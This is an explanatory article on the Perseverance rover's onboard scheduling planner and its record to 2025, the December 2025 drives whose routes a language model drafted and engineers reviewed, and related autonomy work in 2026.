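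In their paper on testing the first release, Parjan and Gaines expected the second release in spring 2024. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the last capabilities the mission wanted were in use by May 2024. The change therefore came seven or eight months after the planner took control, around when the chair's role ended.

The developers had planned a third release that would have let the rover pause an activity for a radio contact, given the planner more control over the instruments on the arm, and helped shorten planning shifts to five hours. The team moved some of its aims into the second release and dropped others, including the pauses. Moffi and colleagues explain that the simpler system already saved enough to meet the mission's objectives.

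### The record to December 2025

The developers have published running totals for the planner's time in control.

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | More than 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | More than 700 |
| Scheduling runs | 6,917 | 10,688 | About 16 per sol |
| Requested activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | More than 12,000 |
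| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | More than 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

The January figures come from Reich and Chien, and the September figures from Chien. The December figures come from the abstract for Chien's talk at a space congress on 7 October 2026.

The planner was in control for roughly 93 percent of the about 700 sols between its first day and 25 September 2025. About half of the remaining sols fell during a break in late 2023, when Mars was behind the Sun.

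The planner was also used for collecting rock samples, which some people had doubted would ever happen. The rover first tried to collect one under the planner's control about a week after the planner entered service. In 2024, the rover drilled the Sapphire Canyon sample from a rock named Cheyava Falls during a three-sol plan run by the planner. NASA announced in September 2025 that the sample contained potential biosignatures, features that might be evidence of ancient life. Scientists and operators chose the rock, but the mission relied on the planner while collecting one of its most valuable samples.

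### Twenty-five anomaly reports

From October 2023 to early 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, and 25 of them concerned the new planning system. Waldram calls this count a wide net because it includes anything new in how the team worked, on the rover or on the ground. The team caught far more of the problems on the ground, often in simulation, than on Mars. None of the problems led the team to stop using the planner.

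Six reports involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to heating data, one and a half to the planner's flight software and one to a procedure for the ground tools, apparently splitting one between two causes. The rover had carried out 7,810 requested activities by the end of January 2025, a low rate of roughly one such report per 1,300 activities, although one report can cover more than one lost activity.

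One of the software failures happened when the team activated a plan in an unusual way, through the radio link that relays commands from an orbiter. This exposed a flaw that made the planner reject the plan file, and the rover lost planned work. Testers had checked how the planner switched from one plan to the next, but evidently not in this case. Rejecting a file is safer than running a bad plan, but the rover can lose all the work in the file.

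In the other case, the planner failed to find a time for an activity, and its software was only part of the cause. Gaines counts five reports of flaws in the planner's software during roughly the first year, and the mission lost an activity in only these two cases. At other times, an activity missed its expected start but the planner rescheduled it for later.

The heating failures came from the data that engineers prepared for the planner. Under the old method, engineers predicted when each heater should switch on and off. The planner instead needed tables relating temperature to heating time, so that it could set those times itself. Engineers produced this data with new, imperfect scripts, and someone had to check the results by hand. Waldram describes this process as prone to human error.

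Even when the tables are correct, the rover wastes energy on heating if they are based on very cold hardware, and it can lose an activity on a colder morning if they are based on the expected temperature.

Suppose an observation can start only between 09:00 and 09:10, and the tables list an hour of heating. The planner starts the heaters at 08:00, but the morning is colder than predicted and warming takes 75 minutes. It ends at 09:15, after the window has closed, so the planner drops the observation even though nothing on the rover is broken.

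According to Chien, the ground software now adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier whenever a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility. In the example, heating would begin at 07:40 and finish at 08:55, in time for the observation. On a normal morning, the rover would be warm by 08:40 and would have to stay warm for 20 minutes. It would also have to wake earlier and start heating in colder air. The protection therefore uses some of the energy the planner was meant to save.

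Operators had first handled such cases by hand. Hazelrig and colleagues found this tedious, and teaching the whole operations team to apply the workaround consistently would have been even harder.

### Recovering from failures and driving farther

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account from the people who operate the rover. It describes the planner as most valuable when an energy-intensive activity fails, because the planner can cancel the heating and waking time for the rest of that activity and for any later work that depends on it.

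Twice in the planner's first two weeks, on sols 942 and 947, fault protection stopped the rover while it was collecting a sample because of unusual readings from position sensors. Each time, the planner saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team tried again in the next weekend's plan, and the rover finished the sample and drove more than 300 meters. Verma and colleagues estimate that, under the old method, the rover would have needed a sol to recharge before the second attempt, and the team would have needed three more weekday planning shifts to reach the same point.

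The planner can also wait when hardware is not ready. On sol 1250, close to the coldest time of year, the joints at the end of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm than the ground models had predicted. A fixed-time sequence would have tried to move the arm too soon and failed. The planner delayed the activity, and the plan's other constraints left enough room for a later drive. Verma and colleagues estimate that this saved two planning shifts. Slow heating had caused eight failures between sols 142 and 777, when the rover still followed fixed times.

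Most drives that use the rover's autonomous navigation now start earlier, and operators can often let them run a little later. These changes typically add tens of meters to a drive, with a maximum of 75 meters. From October 2023 to September 2024, they added nearly 800 meters in total, a useful but modest gain for a rover that had driven 13 kilometers under the planner by January 2025.

The gain was modest partly because, for much of that first year, operators either avoided autonomous navigation in difficult terrain or limited how far the rover could use it. They attempted the kind of drive they had imagined when they designed the system only once, in a weekend plan starting on sol 1003 that called for nearly 800 meters over two sols. The drive failed on the first sol before autonomous navigation began.

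Operators also learned to help the planner start drives earlier. On sols 1002 and 1226, they ended a drive by turning the rover so that the morning sun would warm its drive motors. With a good heading, the motors can be warm enough to use several hours sooner without heaters.

### More observations

The second release let scientists mark activities as optional, which Waldram says has been particularly useful for atmospheric studies. In one plan, the planner started a movie of dust devils two hours earlier than scheduled, at a better time to see them. A scientist responded that "'optional' is our friend with OBP" (the onboard planner).

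Chien's informal analysis covers more than 300 sols from sol 1319 onward. The rover completed 96 percent of the optional activities, and these added about 7.7 percent to the number of activities the team had requested directly. The completion rate is high partly because operators were cautious. If they had regularly asked for more than the battery could support, the rover would have skipped more of their requests. Some of these observations might also have fitted into a plan with fixed times, so the 7.7 percent may overstate the extra science.

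Chien thinks the planner helps science more by shortening campaigns. If the rover finishes a sol with more charge, the team can often avoid spending a later sol on recharging, so the work that follows happens sooner. The planner has also improved some measurements. With fixed times, cautious heating often left the SHERLOC spectrometer warmer than ideal. The planner can start the heating later, or start the observation as soon as the instrument is ready.

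Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has increased the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done with fixed times. Verma and colleagues consider an accurate estimate nearly impossible over a long period because one saved sol changes every plan that follows.

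### Energy the rover could not store

In its first year, the planner saved about 10 percent of the energy the rover's generator produced. This was more than 20 percent of the energy left for driving, science and other optional uses after fixed needs, such as running the core electronics and keeping the rover warm enough to survive.

But the rover could not use all the energy it saved. Once the battery is full, the rover has to use up any surplus power, so the planner wakes the computer. Early on, Parjan and Gaines put this loss at 20 percent of the savings. Over the full first year, Verma and colleagues found it was about half. The rover wasted more than twice as much energy this way as it used for all its driving in the same period.

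The main cause was that forecasts made on the ground underestimated the battery's charge. Operators stopped adding work when the predicted charge reached its lower limit, but the actual charge stayed more than 12 percentage points above it. This reserve would have powered almost two hours of driving, or more than 200 meters. Weekend plans left even more charge unused. Of 45 three-sol plans, 35 ended with the battery more than 90 percent full, and only one ended below 80 percent. With so much charge left on Monday, the rover was likely to waste energy later in the week.

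The planner had made the rover's schedule much less conservative, but operators were still using conservative models to approve the plan. The team's remedies were to reconcile those models, send more optional activities and let the battery run lower. Operators also planned to let drives continue until the rover's measured charge, rather than its predicted charge, reached the limit. Verma and colleagues calculate that the rover should be able to drive well over a kilometer in a weekend.

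The wasted half still had some benefit, because starting each plan with a fuller battery let operators approve more work, even if the rover later had energy left over. Verma and colleagues could not measure this benefit.

### Planning shifts

In 2018, the Perseverance mission intended to have five-hour planning shifts from landing. Curiosity had started with two teams working a total of 16 hours, and had reduced this to about seven by 2020. With the Onboard Planner, Perseverance's shifts averaged 6.5 hours as of January 2025, according to Waldram. In March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues reported that shifts had become an hour shorter since the planner entered service and that single-sol plans took less than six hours on average.

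The team therefore worked shorter shifts than Curiosity's team but missed its goal. Better ground tools also helped shorten the shifts, so the planner was responsible for only part of the gain.

### The return to fixed times

The mission has gone back to fixed-time sequences for solar conjunction and for an update of the rover's flight software, but not because of an anomaly. It used them for conjunction from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun was between Earth and Mars and interfered with radio signals. Just before then, the planner had helped the rover drive 70 meters farther than predicted to its parking spot, which freed a sol for other work.

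The fallback is still necessary. Hazelrig and colleagues note that operators need fixed-time sequences for software updates and for planning while the rover is in safe mode. Connell and colleagues confirm that the ground software kept all its old functions for special cases.

Waldram explains that the team did not want to use both methods routinely because staff would have to stay familiar with two ways of planning, the ground tools would have to support both, and every switch would need its own procedure. This would lengthen shifts and make commanding mistakes more likely. So before the planner entered service, the team looked for any kind of work the planner could not yet handle. A solution for such work did not have to be perfect, but it had to work with the planner without unreasonably burdening operators.

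### Is the trust justified?

Chien argues that operators were right to trust the planner because there were few anomalies and the team returned to the old method only for solar conjunction. The argument has some force, since the old method still worked and operators had practiced switching back to it. They could have stopped using the planner if it had repeatedly endangered the rover or ruined plans. The team considered the planner riskier than fixed-time sequences at first, but by March 2025 rated it no riskier.

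But the decision to keep a system also depends on what operators would lose by giving it up. Reverting would have meant longer shifts, confusion and the loss of the energy savings. Hazelrig and colleagues write that operators were sending plans that would have broken the power limits under any other method. The longer they did so, the more science they would lose by going back.

The team did not return to fixed times, but that doesn't show that the planner met the standard the team had set beforehand. Before the planner entered service, the team expected to go back to fixed times at the first sign of strange heating behavior. Heating data then caused more of the failed activities than anything else, and the team kept the planner. This may have been the right decision, since the rover lost activities but the published accounts report no damage to it. The team may also have meant the original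 criterion to apply only in the first weeks.

Hazelrig and colleagues write that a new kind of failure can shake experienced operators because they can't understand or fix it as quickly as a simple command error. This sense of helplessness, they write, is "only tolerated by the weight of benefit". The planner's long use is therefore strong evidence that operators found it worth having, but weaker evidence that it rarely makes mistakes.

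Nearly all the figures also come from people who built the system. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), a recent account for a wider audience, was written by three people who worked on it. Verma and colleagues provide a more useful check because they write mainly as operators and describe the wasted energy and the failed long drive as well as the savings. But they work at JPL too, and one of the 12 authors was on the planner's team.

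A better test of reliability would compare how often similar activities failed under each method. The closest published figures concern heating. Slow heating caused eight failures in about 635 sols of fixed-time plans, and faulty heating data caused three or four in the planner's first 430 sols or so. The planner's rate is lower, but the counts are small and cover different kinds of error, so they do not show that the planner is more reliable.

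## Perseverance's AI-planned drives of December 2025: a new kind of planner under full ground review

By December 2025, the Onboard Planner had been revising Perseverance's schedule for more than two years without prior approval from Earth. That month, the mission tried a very different planner under the older practice of approving plans on the ground. Claude, a generative AI model from Anthropic, ran on Earth and proposed two routes. Engineers checked and adjusted its work before sending anything to Mars, and the rover drove the routes on 8 and 10 December.

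JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. The claim is about the route, since Perseverance had been steering itself around rocks for years and the Onboard Planner could already decide when a drive started. Claude chose the waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers had done this on Mars missions for 28 years, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 meters apart.

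The rover's drivers had good reason to want a quicker method. Their team, which also operates the rover's arm and drill, lost 25 people between September 2024 and December 2025, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40 percent of them. Neither JPL nor Anthropic gives these losses as a reason for the demonstration.

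### From orbital images to a drive

JPL's account and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give the main steps:

1. JPL's engineers gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and supplied them to Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
2. Claude analyzed pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
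3. It built a path out of ten-meter segments, then went back over the path and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the earlier Mars Exploration Rovers.
4. Engineers reviewed the route and made small changes. They also ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.
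5. The team sent the commands to Mars, and the rover drove.

Anthropic describes one change, made where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers split that part of the route more precisely.

JPL's article doesn't mention any changes to Claude's route. It describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which can only be true of Claude's draft. It also reports that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but the drivers also had the ground pictures, which led to the correction.

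The figure of 500,000 counts variables, so it doesn't measure how many situations the check covered. JPL says the check was meant to ensure that the instructions were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation, which the mission uses every day, predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. But a simulator relies on its terrain map, so if the map shows firm ground where there is loose sand, the simulated rover will drive across without trouble.

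Sand is a serious danger to Mars rovers. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Human drivers sometimes misjudge sand. In 2024, Perseverance's team expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail because it was moderate and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before, but the surface was so loose that many drives stopped early. A human reviewer is a useful check on a model's reading of the terrain, but can make the same kind of mistake.

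On 8 December, the mission's sol 1707, Perseverance drove 210 meters. Two days later, it drove 246 meters in two and a half hours, or about 98 meters an hour, close to its average of 93 when it steers itself. Neither distance was unusual for the rover, which had covered 412 meters in one sol that June. The two drives made up about one percent of the distance it had driven by 10 December.

These results show that a language model can draft routes that experienced drivers will accept after small corrections. Two drives are far too few to show how often its drafts would be bad. Neither account includes the number of drafts the engineers rejected, or a comparison of Claude's routes with ones that drivers drew independently for the same ground.

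### What AutoNav decided between waypoints

AutoNav, Perseverance's own driving software, photographs the ground as the rover moves and builds a three-dimensional map of hazards. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, the current version looks up to 15 meters ahead, chooses an obstacle-free path and steers the wheels along it.

Operators choose a driving mode, which sets how much of this the rover may do. The table gives Maimone and colleagues' totals up to 11 December 2025, the day after the second AI-planned drive.

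| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth | 23.4% |
| Guarded | Assesses the ground and stops if there is an obstacle in its path | 0.6% |
| Avoid all | Assesses the ground and steers around obstacles and forbidden areas | 75.3% |

JPL often gives a higher figure for driving with AutoNav, more than 90 percent, but this appears to include drives on which the software assessed the terrain without choosing the path.

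AutoNav chose paths on at least the second of the December drives. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options AutoNav compared from moment to moment as black lines fanning out in front of the rover. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* plots the planned route and the rover's actual track on the same orbital image.

*AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026), a talk by the chief technologist of NASA's science directorate, shows three driving decisions on one slide. In June 2021, Perseverance stopped before a rock. In April 2023, AutoNav took it around hazards. In December 2025, Claude planned a whole route. Each decision covers more ground than the one before.

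The route determines what terrain the rover will meet. AutoNav can steer around a boulder too small to see from orbit, but its view extends only 15 meters, so it cannot detect that a promising valley ends in dunes 100 meters further on. At Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometer wide, human planners mapped the general route and AutoNav found the way between the rocks. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that the crossing took about a third of the time other Mars rovers would have needed.

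AutoNav also works within limits that people set. Drivers mark forbidden areas, called keepout zones, before the drive, and they set the steepest tilt the rover may attempt, which was only 16 degrees at first. For two months in 2024, the ground was too steep or rocky for the rover to use AutoNav.

AutoNav uses camera images to detect hazards by their shape, so it could classify flat, loose sand as safe. The rover measures wheel slip and stops when there is too much, but by then it is already on the sand. This made the drivers' correction at the sand ripples more important than a similar correction near a large rock, which AutoNav would probably have avoided by itself.

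Claude's ten-meter segments may have left AutoNav less freedom than usual. If every segment ended at a waypoint, the rover had to return to the planned line far more often than it would with waypoints 100 meters apart. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says how many waypoints were in the final commands.

### Testing an algorithm and checking a route

AutoNav and the Onboard Planner's scheduler both follow fixed algorithms, so engineers can test a version thoroughly before the rover uses it and then rely on those tests for many sols. Maimone and colleagues report that for an AutoNav update in 2025, engineers simulated many drives under varied conditions to justify changes such as a higher tilt limit. They then had to repeat earlier tests on the rover's full-size twin, and a group of approvers had to accept the software before it went to Mars.

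The twin was missing several wheel motors, which engineers had removed to find out how long such motors last. The mission installed the update that August anyway, but kept the new driving features switched off until their tests were complete. Some were still off months later. Engineers could install the update this way because they knew which features were new and could disable them separately.

The scheduler's designers proved that it always finishes, which in one respect gives engineers even more reason to trust it. They can also replay its decisions on the ground.

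JPL and Anthropic describe checks on Claude's routes, which were simulated, reviewed and corrected. They report no proof about the model and no test campaign like the scheduler's. They also don't compare the two kinds of assurance, so the comparison that follows is inference.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same images and instructions can produce different routes. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but they still cannot trace a waypoint to a rule as they can trace a skipped activity to a priority or a battery limit. If Claude misreads a sand ripple, engineers can give it better instructions or more images, but they cannot correct one line of the model and repeat only the affected tests. They need new evidence that the change has not made its other answers worse.

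A proof that the planning software will finish matters much less on the ground than on the rover. If Claude had failed to produce a route, the drivers could have drawn one by hand. On board, a time limit could stop a language model that ran too long, but the rover might then have no route.

Reviewers can check each route without understanding how Claude produced it. They can look at the waypoints on a map, compare them with pictures and simulate the drive. A route for one drive is small enough to check this way, and the rover can wait during the review. The Onboard Planner's schedules, however, change too often for a team on Earth to review each one in time.

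The disadvantage is that the team must repeat the review for every drive. A successful test of the scheduler is evidence that it will work on later sols, whereas approving Claude's route on 8 December provided little assurance about the one on 10 December. Reviewers also have to stay careful when most routes turn out to be good, which may be hard for a team that has lost many of its members.

Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude would halve route planning time. The company has an interest in a favorable figure and gives no measurements. The total time saved would depend on whether the estimate includes the ground review and how much of that review the drivers would keep.

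For these two drives, the operators approved specific routes, much as they would have approved a colleague's, so they did not have to decide whether Claude was reliable in general. They had to make that harder judgment about AutoNav and the Onboard Planner, because they would not see the software's decisions until afterwards.

### What followed in 2026

JPL does not appear to have announced a third AI-planned drive or a change in how it reviews such routes. Maimone and colleagues' review of the rover's driving up to 21 December 2025 does not discuss the two demonstrations. When Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world, at 45.2 kilometers in October 2026, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints that rover planners on Earth select. This suggests that people still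 routinely chose the routes.

In JPL's January announcement, Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the rover's team, looked forward to generative AI helping rovers drive a kilometer at a time with less work for operators. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, imagined intelligent systems on board rovers, helicopters and drones as well as on Earth. Neither named a mission or a date for running a language model on a spacecraft. Anthropic speculated further in its article about probes finding their own way through the oceans of distant moons.

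In February 2026, Perseverance gained the ability to work out its position on board, using conventional image processing to match its pictures against a HiRISE map in its memory. Without this, the rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain as it drives, which limits how far it can safely go in one plan.

The program runs on a commercial processor more than 20 times faster than the rover's main computers. The processor's memory has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 bits that could not reliably hold a value. The rover therefore avoids the parts of memory containing those bits, repeats the calculation, and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimeters. On 2 February, after a 159-meter drive, the first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical answers and the rover updated its position.

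Engineers could run a language model twice in the same way, but agreement between the runs would be weaker evidence that the result was correct. Comparing them would help catch a memory error, but both runs could misread the same patch of sand. The processor also has only 2 gigabytes of memory, far less than large language models normally need.

Researchers are working on smaller parts of the problem. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model that learned from Perseverance's wheel tracks by comparing pictures of the ground with how the rover's suspension responded there, so people did not have to label the terrain by hand. The researchers combined the model's scores with an ordinary map of obstacles and tested the result on a rover on Earth, mostly on flat ground with large rocks.

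*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can relate pictures to written descriptions. Given a description of ground that is safe to cross, the model scores every pixel of a camera image, and a conventional planner uses the scores to find the fastest path. The researchers tested this on a physical rover on Earth and on 200 simulated terrains. In both projects, the learned model assesses the ground and a separate algorithm plans the path, so engineers could still test the algorithm in the usual way.
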